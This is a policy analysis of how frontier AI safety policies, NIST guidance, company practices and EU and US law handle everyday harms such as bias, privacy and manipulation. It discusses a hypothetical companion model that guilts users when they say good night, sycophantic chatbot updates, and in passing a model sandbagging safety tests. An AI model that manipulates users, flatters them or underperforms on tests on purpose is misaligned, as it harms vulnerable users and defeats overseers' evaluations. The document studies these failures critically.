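A hypothetical app with two million users offers a friendly companion with a name, a voice and a long memory. The model has learned, without anyone planning it, to make users feel guilty when they say good night. An assessor decides to assess the app with the NIST profile.

The first stage goes well. The assessor notes that the app is meant to relieve loneliness, that some users are teenagers, and that people may turn to it in a crisis. NIST suggests involving users in tests that include "crisis situations", so the assessor runs such tests with users. NIST also suggests considering psychological effects, such as emotional entanglement, when setting risk tiers, so the assessor puts the app in a high tier.

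Bias and privacy are manageable too, because tests for both produce results that an engineer could use. To check for bias, testers hold the same conversation in several dialects and compare the replies. To check privacy, they try to get the companion to reveal one user's secrets to another.

The companion's personality makes some of NIST's suggested measurements hard to interpret. NIST suggests recording humanlike features in a system, such as "mentions of human feelings". These would be unusual in a spreadsheet program, but they appear in nearly every message from a companion because customers pay for them, and the profile sets no limit on how many are acceptable. NIST also suggests considering whether to gauge users' feelings about the system by analyzing the sentiment of their comments. The experiments on sycophancy showed that people tend to like chatbots that flatter them, so positive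 comments could be a sign of flattery.

The assessor therefore has to invent a test. Testers say good night 500 times, and the companion replies with an appeal to guilt 90 times, or 18 percent. If the replies are independent, someone who says good night once a day has about a 75 percent chance of getting at least one such reply in a week.

The company could run a field experiment, which NIST also recommends, to find out whether this does harm. Suppose it gives 10,000 consenting users the usual version and 10,000 others one that simply says good night. After six months, 3.6 percent of the first group and 3.0 percent of the second have stopped seeing a close friend. Across two million users, that difference would be 12,000 people. Suppose the first group also feels slightly less lonely in the evenings.

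The profile gives the company no way to weigh 12,000 lost friendships against many slightly better evenings, and it sets no threshold above which the company must change the app. The company must compare the result with its "organizational risk tolerance", which it sets itself. If the version that causes the lost friendships also keeps subscribers for longer, the company has a strong reason to set that tolerance high.

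The assessment would still have been worth doing, because without it the company might never have learned about the guilt or the friendships. A regulator or a court could also later ask what the company did with the results. NIST suggests considering users' emotional entanglement with a system before retiring it. Closing the app overnight could hurt the people who depend on it most.

### The unfinished revision of NIST's framework

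In its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its *AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST (2026) included the task in a presentation in March 2026. In June, NIST stated on the framework's page that version 1.0 "is being revised", and it still offered the 2024 profile there. In August, more than a year after the instruction, NIST still described the revision as in progress, and version 1.0, from 2023, remained in use.

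The instruction does not mention privacy or bias, but it could still affect the framework's coverage of bias. The clearest candidate for removal is a passage recommending teams that reflect "demographic diversity". NIST could delete that passage without changing its fairness tests. If it read "equity" more broadly, it might also cut its warnings about inequitable outcomes, which are part of the reason for testing fairness. Removing the material on misinformation would reduce the framework's already thin coverage of manipulation. The instruction applies to the framework and does not mention the generative AI profile, though NIST would presumably want the two to agree.

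The OECD, whose members include the United States, moved in the opposite direction by adding misinformation and disinformation to its principles in May 2024. A company that follows both texts could soon find guidance on addressing misinformation only in the OECD's.

NIST has meanwhile published new material to supplement the old framework. In April 2026 it published a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, such as power grids. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes draft templates for the information that developers publish about their systems. The following month, NIST released a draft method for organizations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on standard tests, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports. This could help with deployment-context harm because a benefits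 office could design a test around its own files, although the method would not define what result is good enough.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The change has little to do with the framework's content, and Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that it leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. NIST renamed its web page *Super intelligence* (2017) within a day or so, but the page still calls the framework by its old name.

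### Criticisms and replies

Critics often call the lists vague. The OECD wants to avoid "undue harm" and "unreasonable" risks, and people who disagree about a particular system will usually disagree about how those words apply to it. The defense is that a text meant for both hospital scanners and shopping assistants has to be general. The OECD wanted its standard to be flexible enough to last, and the EU expert group wrote that its guidelines needed adapting to each application, perhaps with additional guidance for particular sectors. This justifies the texts as a starting point, but it doesn't justify a company citing them as proof that its product is safe.

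The properties can also conflict. To test a hiring tool for ethnic bias, an employer needs to know or guess applicants' ethnicity, which good privacy practice would normally avoid. To notice that a lonely user is becoming dependent, the maker of a companion app may have to analyze months of intimate conversations. The OECD calls its principles "complementary" and asks readers to consider them as a whole, which does not help much in either case. NIST suggests documenting trade-offs, which at least leaves a record that others can criticize. A general framework may not be able to do more, since the right balance for a bank is unlikely to be right for a suicide helpline.

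The lack of a stopping rule is more serious. NIST suggests that organizations set minimum standards for release and specific criteria for deactivating a system, but it does not supply the numbers. Developers with frontier safety policies also choose their own thresholds, but they publish them, however imprecise some are, so outsiders can complain if a developer ignores them. A company can follow the NIST profile without telling anyone its risk tolerance. Publishing a limit, such as the largest gap it would accept in a paired-application test, would fix much of this.

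Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt raise the deeper objection that European policy confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk. A tool can pose an acceptable risk without being trustworthy. For example, a benefits office might reasonably accept a tool with a 1 percent error rate because its staff make more mistakes than that. But a claimant who cannot find out why her payments stopped, or get anyone to look at her file, still has no good reason to trust the tool. The same confusion appears in the US, where NIST writes that managing risks will "enhance trustworthiness, and in turn, cultivate public trust", as if each led naturally to the next.

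A defender could reply that parts of the lists have little to do with the size of a risk. The OECD says people harmed by a system should be able to challenge its output, and all three lists include accountability. These protections give people grounds for trust that an error rate cannot, and they were largely what the Dutch parents lacked. The reply works less well for the companion app. Its users already trust it, in some cases more than they trust their friends, and that trust helps make its appeals to guilt effective.

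## Who does the work that frontier policies leave out

A company can test its chatbot against every item in a trustworthy-AI framework, get poor results and release it anyway. The consequences depend on the company's other rules and on the law. Anthropic and OpenAI both cite their other rules to explain why their frontier safety policies are narrow. They test for bias and for harm to distressed users, but rarely say what result would stop a release. Some laws can stop a release, though the most demanding European duties will not apply before December 2027.

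### Anthropic's rules for everyday harms

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) leaves misinformation, incitement to violence, fraud and abuse to the company's Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with its products. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a harm framework that staff use to help write that policy. The framework's five dimensions are physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic's New AI Harm Framework Invites Risk Nuance to Today's Models*, the psychological dimension includes effects on both mental health and how well people think.

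The five dimensions cover most of the harms below the thresholds. For example, a biased hiring tool causes economic harm, and a companion app that makes users feel guilty causes psychological harm and may reduce their autonomy. The framework also has no minimum number of victims, so a harm can count even if it is far from catastrophic.

But Anthropic describes the framework as a way of thinking about harm "rather than a formal grading system". Staff consider how likely and widespread a misuse would be, then use their judgment. Because the framework doesn't grade harms, it has no grade at which anyone must act. Like Google's manipulation threshold, it also emphasizes misuse, so it is poorly suited to a chatbot that flatters ordinary users.

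Anthropic enforces the Usage Policy with classifiers, versions of Claude that check conversations for violations as they happen. The company can then add instructions to steer the reply, block it, or close the account. It also summarizes individual interactions and looks for patterns across an account that suggest an automated influence operation. This method could in principle detect some cumulative harms, but Anthropic uses it to find people who break its rules, and a lonely user who talks to Claude for five hours a day has not broken any.

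Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how it handles subjects such as self-harm, including in long conversations. To test for bias, it asks the model about topics such as jobs and healthcare and checks whether mentioning someone's gender, race or religion changes the answer. In one case, testers found that a tool for letting Claude operate a computer could help people send spam, so Anthropic built new ways to detect and block this before the launch. A problem far below any catastrophic threshold can therefore change a product before release, at least when the company chooses to act.

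### What a poor result leads to

Anthropic's recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, include several poor results. In June 2026, the company reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at responding to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat website, and released the models.

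That change to Anthropic's website was quick, but it would not necessarily have helped a teenager using a product that another company had built on Claude, because those companies write their own system prompts. Retraining the model would have helped users of both the website and those products.

In July, Anthropic found Claude Opus 5 about as good as Opus 4.8 on user wellbeing, child safety and bias. Its September results for Mythos 5.1 were mixed, and the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A better system prompt again helped on claude.ai, and Anthropic released this model too.

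These summaries compare each model mainly with earlier versions of Claude, a moving baseline that can hide a slow decline. A fixed standard, such as a limit on the share of conversations about suicide that go badly, would prevent this. The summaries also have no heading for privacy, although some of the Usage Policy tests may cover it.

Anthropic limits who can use a model based on its ability to help with weapons or hacking, but it has no similar restriction for a model that handles distressed users badly. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it launched in November, are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company can offer Fable to everyone because it has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organizations have to apply for access to Mythos.

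The system card has the same division. It puts the tests under the Responsible Scaling Policy and those for "safeguards and harmlessness" in different chapters, according to the chapter-by-chapter commentary in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Manipulation appears in a section on malicious influence campaigns, so here too Anthropic treats it partly as something organized groups do with Claude.

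The OECD published Anthropic's answers to a set of questions from the G7 (Anthropic, 2025). One question was how testing leads to action on the risks it finds. Anthropic referred readers to the risk assessment section of its Transparency Hub. As of July 2026, that section lists nine kinds of testing and review but does not mention any result that would delay a model. Anthropic regularly publishes reports on whether to continue developing and deploying its models given their risks, but it does so under its policy on catastrophic risk.

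A poor result on bias or wellbeing may still have delayed a Claude model without outsiders knowing. Anthropic could, for example, have held one back for a week to fix its system prompt. But a company that has not said in advance what would count as failure can always decide that a result is good enough.

### OpenAI's rules for its models and customers

OpenAI divides the work between its Model Spec, which includes rules on fairness, privacy and sycophancy, and its usage policies, which describe what customers may do. Since October 2025 the usage policies have prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, housing and credit without human review.

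That rule applies to the hiring tool, but it is easy to satisfy without fixing the problem. A recruiter who glances at the top ten names and approves them has reviewed the decision, even if the software unfairly ranked a better applicant 40th. OpenAI would have trouble detecting this because it sees the text that passes through its models but not what the recruiter does.

After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let behavior problems block a launch. In that respect, it has gone further than Anthropic on releases. But OpenAI has not published a pass mark, so the promise depends on the judgment of the people who approved that update, or their successors.

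### What developers publish about social impacts

Outsiders can judge this work only from what the companies publish. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined the reports that accompanied 186 model releases and 248 evaluations published after release, mostly by outsiders. It covered seven subjects, including bias, privacy and unequal performance across groups. On each subject, a report scored 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results and 3 for enough detail to understand how the developer got them.

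The developers' reports averaged 0.77 and the outside evaluations 2.64. Some of this difference comes from how the researchers collected the material. They found outside papers by searching for each subject, so a paper that didn't cover a subject would not have been in the sample for it, while a developer's report got a zero for every subject it left out. A report with a perfect section on bias and nothing else would average only 0.43 across the seven subjects. Outsiders probably do publish more detail, but the averages exaggerate the difference.

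The changes over time do not have this problem, because they compare developers' reports with one another. Weighted by the number of models, the quarterly scores for bias average 0.94 in 2022, 0.87 in 2023, 0.58 in 2024 and 0.57 in the first nine months of 2025. The bias score rose from 0.32 to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, but only 11 models came out then, so a few careful developers could explain the rise. Privacy scores never averaged more than about 0.3 in any of those years.

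The mix of companies also changed over the period, but Reuel and colleagues found declines within individual companies too. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release. The decline in reporting on environmental impact was even clearer, although companies had shown in earlier years that they could report it.

The researchers also interviewed ten people who work for developers. One said bias is "not a priority right now" and that the company downplays it because of the political climate. The same person said evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business results or are legally required. Another thought companies concentrate on toxic language because it embarrasses them, while bias is less likely to damage their reputation. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are, but the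 responses fit the pattern in the scores.

Google had the highest average of the large developers, at 1.30. OpenAI had 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. Anthropic scored 1.22 for bias but only 0.11 for privacy, which means most of its reports did not mention privacy tests. Cohere, whose frontier policy Stelling and colleagues rated lowest, scored 1.83 for bias, higher than OpenAI or Anthropic. A company can therefore have a weak policy on catastrophes and still report on bias relatively well.

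Reuel and colleagues measured how much companies disclose but did not judge the quality of the tests. They also left out manipulation and everything that depends on a particular use.

Stanford HAI found similar gaps. Its researchers checked whether the developers of seven leading models had reported results on nine well-known tests of safety and responsibility. One test measures bias, and another measures whether a model can talk someone into paying money. Most of the 63 possible results were missing, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two tests. By contrast, nearly all developers reported their models' scores in mathematics and programming.

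Developers may have done the work even where the entries are empty. Stanford HAI notes that companies run internal tests but rarely disclose the results in a form that others can compare. Companies are also becoming less open in general. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, though changes to some of the index's questions that year may explain part of the fall.

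Companion chatbots get especially little attention. Stanford HAI describes a test of four models on 368 prompts from users seeking companionship. The models encouraged attachment (for example, by acting human or agreeing when they should not have) more often than they set limits on it. A separate study of more than 35,000 conversation excerpts from users of the companion app Replika found harms ranging from verbal abuse to privacy violations. Most safety frameworks do not cover harm that arises in such relationships, because they were designed to address false statements and toxic language.

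### Current harms and frontier policies compared

The Future of Life Institute grades companies separately on frontier safety policies and current harms. Comparing the two grades gives a rough idea of whether companies that do well on one also do well on the other.

| Company | Frontier safety policy | Current harms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
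| Meta | C- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- |
| DeepSeek | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F |

The three leading companies get similar grades for their frontier policies and for their handling of current harms. Among the lower-ranked companies, the two grades are only weakly related. Meta and xAI have published frontier policies but scored lower on current harms than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have published none.

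This is weak evidence about the policies themselves. Meta and xAI have large consumer products in English-speaking countries, where journalists and courts are likely to notice harm. Reviewers cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety, as well as Grok's sexualized images. They might not have heard about similar problems with a Chinese product. The grades also cover military use, which has little to do with bias or manipulation.

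The Future of Life Institute admits that its grades for current harms probably understate the damage. The grades rely on standard tests and reported incidents, which do not measure slow effects such as people losing the ability to think for themselves. One reviewer called the result "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The institute wants to add harder-to-measure harms to later editions.

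Anthropic's results show how much ratings depend on what an audit measures. The company has the best grade for current harms in this index and one of the lower scores for disclosure in the study by Reuel and colleagues. Both could be accurate, because a company may have a fairly well-behaved model and publish little about its testing.

### Businesses that deploy AI

Developers cannot do all of this work, because much of the harm depends on where someone uses a system. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey, the share of businesses with no policy on responsible AI fell from 24 percent in 2024 to 11 percent in 2025. The average business scored 2.3 on a four-point scale, where 2 means it is still building responsible AI practices into its work and 3 means all the necessary practices are in place.

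When asked what influences their practices, 60 percent of these businesses named the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, while 33 percent named NIST's voluntary framework. Businesses that named the GDPR may not obey it, but the answers fit what the developer told the interviewers about doing tests when regulation requires them.

### European bans and delayed duties

The EU's AI Act has prohibited certain uses of AI since February 2025, regardless of how capable the model is. One ban covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and are likely to cause them significant harm. Another covers exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

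These bans come much closer to covering everyday manipulation than any frontier policy does. They can apply even if the distortion was an effect of the system rather than its aim, which matters for the companion app that learned to use guilt. The law's introduction also mentions harm that accumulates over time. But "significant harm" is difficult to prove. Losing touch with a close friend over six months might qualify, but buying an unnecessary coat almost certainly would not. Older consumer law protects the coat buyer better, because it already prohibits shops from lying about their stock.

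The Act's list of high-risk uses is its most important part for addressing bias and errors in particular settings. It includes software that screens job applicants and systems that help decide who receives public benefits. The maker of such a system must check its data for bias, keep records, and design the system so that people can oversee it. A system that does not meet these requirements may not be sold in the EU. The trustworthy-AI frameworks have no such stopping rule, although the Act does not specify how much bias is too much.

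These duties were supposed to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. They also agreed to ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, in response to harm that was already happening.

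Applicants still have some protection during the delay. Discrimination has long been illegal in the EU, and the GDPR gives people rights against important decisions that a machine makes alone. But those laws mostly help someone who already suspects a problem, while the delayed duties would require the software's maker to look for problems before selling the software.

Some systems may avoid the Act's high-risk duties because it exempts certain tools that only do preparatory work for a human decision, unless they profile people. A benefits office could argue that its summarizing tool merely shortens files for the staff who decide. If the tool omits a date and the staff never open the original file, the claimant could still lose her payments.

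### American state laws

The United States has no general federal law on AI, so much of the new legislation comes from the states. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell workers and applicants when they use it for decisions such as hiring. California applied its employment discrimination rules to automated systems in October 2025. From January 2027, its privacy rules will require many businesses to explain automated decisions about jobs, loans and housing, and in some cases to let people opt out.

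Colorado shows how hard it is to keep a broader law. In 2024 it passed an act that would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It postponed the act to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one. The new act relies more on notices and human review and takes effect in 2027. In December 2025, President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome.

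American employment law has something like a threshold for bias. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a hiring method deserves scrutiny if it selects one group at less than four-fifths the rate of another. A tool that shortlists 42 percent of one group and 26 percent of another falls well short, with a ratio of 62 percent. If the rates are 20 percent and 19 percent, the ratio is 95 percent and the tool passes, even though it could still wrongly reject thousands of people if enough employers use it. The rule measures a system's effect on applicants and works equally well for a simple program and an advanced model.

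Enforcement has weakened. In April 2025, Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about neutral-looking practices that disadvantage a group. Individuals can still sue, as Derek Mobley sued Workday, but they rarely have the records a government investigator could demand.

New York and California also have laws on companion chatbots. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's law, in force since January 2026, adds protections for minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break, and lets people who are harmed sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators covered by California's law must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

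Both laws deal mainly with the most dangerous moments and with users who forget that the companion is a machine. Neither prohibits an app from making an adult feel guilty for saying good night, which may happen even when the user knows the companion is software.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without an AI-specific law. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The commission has held since 1980 that a small harm to many people can be substantial. It could therefore add up the $2 losses from a shopping assistant, which California's "single incident" definition of catastrophic risk would not allow.

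In September 2025, the commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The commission can use these inquiries to obtain internal test results that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes, and might learn whether a poor result has ever delayed a release. It has not established that either company broke the law.

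The commission usually acts after the harm has happened, and it generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice unless the company also broke a specific rule or order. It has no authority over a government office that uses a bad tool. Its priorities can change quickly when a new president appoints its leaders.

### The UK institute's change of scope

When the UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it expected the institute to examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

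With this change, the UK lost a likely source of tests for bias. The institute has skilled evaluators and early access to some unreleased models, which a discrimination regulator generally lacks. The change did not make any biased system legal, because the institute was never a regulator. Separate authorities still enforce British law on discrimination and data protection. The institute still studies manipulation, and it supported the experiments comparing chatbots with expert persuaders, so its scope is wider than its new name suggests.

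The American counterpart also dropped the word "safety" from its name a few months later. A developer that wants a government to test a new model for weapons risks can now go to either institute, but it has no equally obvious place to have a model tested for bias before release.

### Responsibility for each kind of harm

The table covers the main arrangements in the EU, the UK and the United States as of December 2026. The column for binding duties excludes company policies because companies can change them at will.

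| Kind of harm | Who is responsible | Binding duty | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Employers and other users of AI, software makers, courts and equality regulators | Discrimination law; EU duties to look for bias from December 2027 | Applicants rarely have the evidence to sue; US federal agencies give many such cases low priority |
| Privacy violations | Developers, businesses that hold the data, and data protection authorities | GDPR and similar UK law; some US state laws | Data protection law may not cover a private user who looks up a stranger; developers publish few test results |
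| Harmful manipulation | Developers, app makers and consumer protection agencies | EU bans on serious manipulation; laws against deceptive selling; state laws on companion chatbots | Pressure that is honest but relentless is hard to challenge; proof of significant harm may come late |
| Cumulative harm | Nobody has overall responsibility | Only indirect duties, such as US law on unfair practices | No agency tracks the combined effect of many companies' products |
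| Deployment-context harm | The organization using the system, its supplier and the regulator for that field | Existing law on negligence and public decisions; EU high-risk duties from December 2027 | Tools that only prepare a human decision may be exempt; supplier and user may each expect the other to test |

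## Whether leaving these harms out is defensible

Gaps in other rules do not by themselves show that frontier safety policies should cover more. If nobody checks a benefits office's software, a government could hire inspectors without changing the developer's rules on bioweapons. Anthropic and OpenAI have good reasons for treating catastrophes separately, but most of those reasons depend on someone else dealing with the other harms.

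### Protected attention for catastrophes

If one committee at an AI company handled every kind of harm, it would probably spend most of its time on complaints about bias and privacy, which arrive daily, often from journalists or lawyers. Evidence about bioweapons would arrive only a few times a year, as an ambiguous test score with no victims yet. A separate policy for risks like bioweapons guards against this imbalance, which is roughly why OpenAI set its threshold so high and why Anthropic prefers not to widen its policy.

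Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments work best where prevention is feasible and important. He suggests that when a risk builds up over many small incidents, it may be better to notice and react than to make promises in advance. A tripwire also gives a company something to prepare for. Anthropic had to hire heavily in areas such as security to have a reasonable chance of finishing its safeguards before its models needed them. A company can't prepare for bias in this way, because existing models are already biased.

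If-then commitments can also gain support from people who disagree about how soon the danger will come, because those who think it is far off expect the commitments to require little more than testing. Rules on discrimination might lose some of that support, because people disagree about which unequal outcomes are unfair.

Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said in 2023 that once humanity is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter." This is a reason to rank extinction first, but not to neglect everything else. If the chance of extinction were 5 percent, there would be a 95 percent chance that people would have to live with any harm done by hiring tools.

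Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, quote Tegmark's remark as an example of the view they oppose. They argue that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed rather than how severely, so harm to Black people is treated as less urgent. They had a language model sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of the yearly total. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race in the title or abstract, and none named Black communities.

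Part of this gap exists because the sorting rules put research on discrimination under ethics. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm as a safety problem, although some were about safety measures, such as toxicity filters, that harm speakers of African American English. This result depends less on the sorting rules.

Ethics papers focused on race rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, while the total number of papers roughly tripled, so the figures do not show that safety research pushed other work out. Only 28 of the safety papers were about subjects such as biological risk, dangerous capabilities or scheming AI systems, so catastrophes get little attention at these conferences too. Much of the work on catastrophes may appear elsewhere, since the study left out workshops, preprints and company reports.

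### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Critics often object that giving catastrophes special attention takes attention from present harms. *Big bang, low bar*, an article that disputes this view, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar argument in *Scientific American* that year.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the idea in three survey experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. One group read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York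 Times* so that they would differ only in topic.

The results mostly count against the idea that existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not lower ratings of its ability to cause immediate harm. If anything, those ratings rose slightly. In every group of the June study, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

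One result points the other way. In the May study, the existential headlines lowered participants' ratings of how much impact immediate harms would have if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop was just short of statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The larger June study found a rise of 0.11 points. Its figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, so the true effect is unlikely to be a fall as large as May's. Neither study can show the effect of seeing such headlines for years.

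Even a perfect experiment of this kind would not show how companies spend their money. A person can become more worried about extinction without worrying less about bias, but a company that moves ten evaluators from bias tests to bioweapons tests has ten fewer people testing for bias until it hires replacements. Public concern affects that decision only indirectly, through laws, customers and the press. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against the idea that individuals get distracted, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

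The UK institute's decision to stop working on bias is closer to what the critics fear. But the government presented the decision as a turn towards security, and talk of extinction may have had little to do with it.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the distraction argument step by step. Critics argue, for example, that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then distracts from present harms. The paper offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry about existential risk. It also notes that companies show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands. But it accepts that technology executives may distract from present harms when they resist regulation and argue for regulating themselves.

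On this evidence, a company can write a separate policy for catastrophes without making the public care less about bias. Finding out whether the company then spends less on bias would require budgets that companies generally do not publish.

### Remedies that do not fit

The standard responses in a frontier policy are to secure the model's weights, restrict who can use it, and delay or halt it if those measures are not ready. Securing the weights of a biased model would protect almost nobody, because the harm comes from paying customers who use it as intended. Halting a general-purpose model because it ranks job applicants unfairly would also take it away from programmers, translators and students. It would make more sense to keep the model out of hiring until someone fixes the bias.

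This is a strong argument against giving bias the same response as bioweapons, but a policy can have more than one response, as OpenAI's already does. If OpenAI suspects a model of deliberately doing badly on a safety test, for instance, it will use a more thorough test or assume that the model is more capable than it looks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by Deepika Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests another response, which is to limit a model's uses. A model with even a slight risk of leaking private information might be unsuitable for health records but acceptable in other fields.

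For some everyday harms, a halt is the right remedy. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days, and X could have switched off Grok's editing of real people's photographs just as quickly. Neither step required giving up the rest of the product.

### Leaving the rest to other teams and laws

Developers also argue that others are better placed to handle familiar harms. This is largely true for bias, since courts have decades of experience with discrimination and employers have the records. For persuasion, OpenAI points to its support for state laws on labels that show where a picture or video came from, and to its work with C2PA, an industry group that develops them. These labels could help someone who sees a fake video of a politician, but they would not protect users from a chatbot that flatters them.

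In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepts that society and OpenAI's other teams should handle milder persuasion. His objection concerns the top level in OpenAI's earlier policy, a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. He doubts that laws and labels would be enough against such a model, even if people expected it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether AI persuasion will stay mild. In experiments so far, much of the effect faded within months, but this does not show how a far more persuasive model would behave.

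Leaving these harms out of frontier safety policies is defensible if other safeguards cover them. Several of those safeguards are missing or weak, because developers rarely say what result would stop a release and Europe's main duties do not begin until December 2027. Karnofsky himself expects voluntary commitments to be insufficient in the long run and wants the law to be stricter than the rules companies would choose. He was writing about catastrophes, but companies have made even fewer firm commitments about everyday harms.

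### Whether a narrow policy is easier to verify

An outsider can follow four thresholds more easily than forty, and a policy that covers everything may promise very little. But weak promises come from vague writing, which is common in narrow policies too. Stelling and colleagues gave low scores to the two policies that include discrimination, NVIDIA's (16 percent) and Cohere's (8 percent), but also to three that don't, from xAI (16 percent), Magic (11 percent) and Naver (10 percent).

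Most of the policies hedge major decisions, including pauses, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. xAI had promised to share test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that describes a model and reports those results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that no standardized external audits check whether developers follow their frameworks.

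Some of the excluded harms are easier to verify than the included ones. Anyone with access to a hiring tool can send it pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's group, while testing whether a model could help build a bioweapon requires rare expertise and secrecy. If a developer promised to keep the gap between two groups below one percentage point on a published test, that promise would be among the easiest in its policy to check.

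### Companies draw the boundary themselves

At the Seoul summit, companies agreed that they should set thresholds with input from trusted outsiders, including their own governments where appropriate. Stelling and colleagues gave nearly every company's policy a score of zero on seeking outside guidance about how much risk is acceptable. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored above 10 percent on explaining why they leave risks out. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including risks but do not explain how each excluded risk fails to meet them.

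Cohere explains some of its exclusions. It leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and AI systems that copy themselves because it considers research on those dangers too immature, but it includes discrimination. OpenAI leaves out discrimination and tracks the possibility that AI will speed up its own improvement. Each company's reasoning sounds sensible by itself, yet their lists are nearly opposite. Which harms to include is a choice, and people who might be harmed have had very little part in making it.

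OpenAI's criteria of novelty and speed exclude many everyday harms by design. Mowshowitz could find only one technical reason for dropping persuasion, the requirement that a harm be instantaneous or impossible to remedy, which Meta proposed first. He partly defends this requirement because there is less need to prepare for a harm that people can deal with once it starts. But successful persuasion may be hard to reverse, because people persuaded of something false do not want to be corrected. Most Claude users who showed signs of a distorted belief still held it at the end of the conversation. A better test than speed would be whether anyone is likely to notice a harm and able to reverse it in practice.

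The novelty criterion can also exclude old practices that AI makes more common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent among the prominent risks that frontier frameworks emphasize less.

Small harms may also add up to severe ones. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues, much as Kasirzadeh does, that present harms from AI could worsen other threats to humanity, but it leaves the likelihoods to later research. An argument this uncertain justifies including a way to add a small harm to a frontier policy if it grows, but not covering every small harm from the start.

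### Thresholds based on outcomes

Raman and colleagues set out to write thresholds for dangerous capabilities that malicious people could use. After consulting other researchers, companies and civil society groups, they concluded that the most probable harms would come from the cumulative effect of AI systems in areas such as healthcare and lending. Their final version therefore covers eight categories, including several that depend on outcomes:

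- Discrimination: the model does worse than accepted industry standards on fairness tests, and this leads to a substantial gap in outcomes between groups.
- Toxic content: the model complies with requests for illegal material, or its output has a strong link to large-scale violence or human rights violations.
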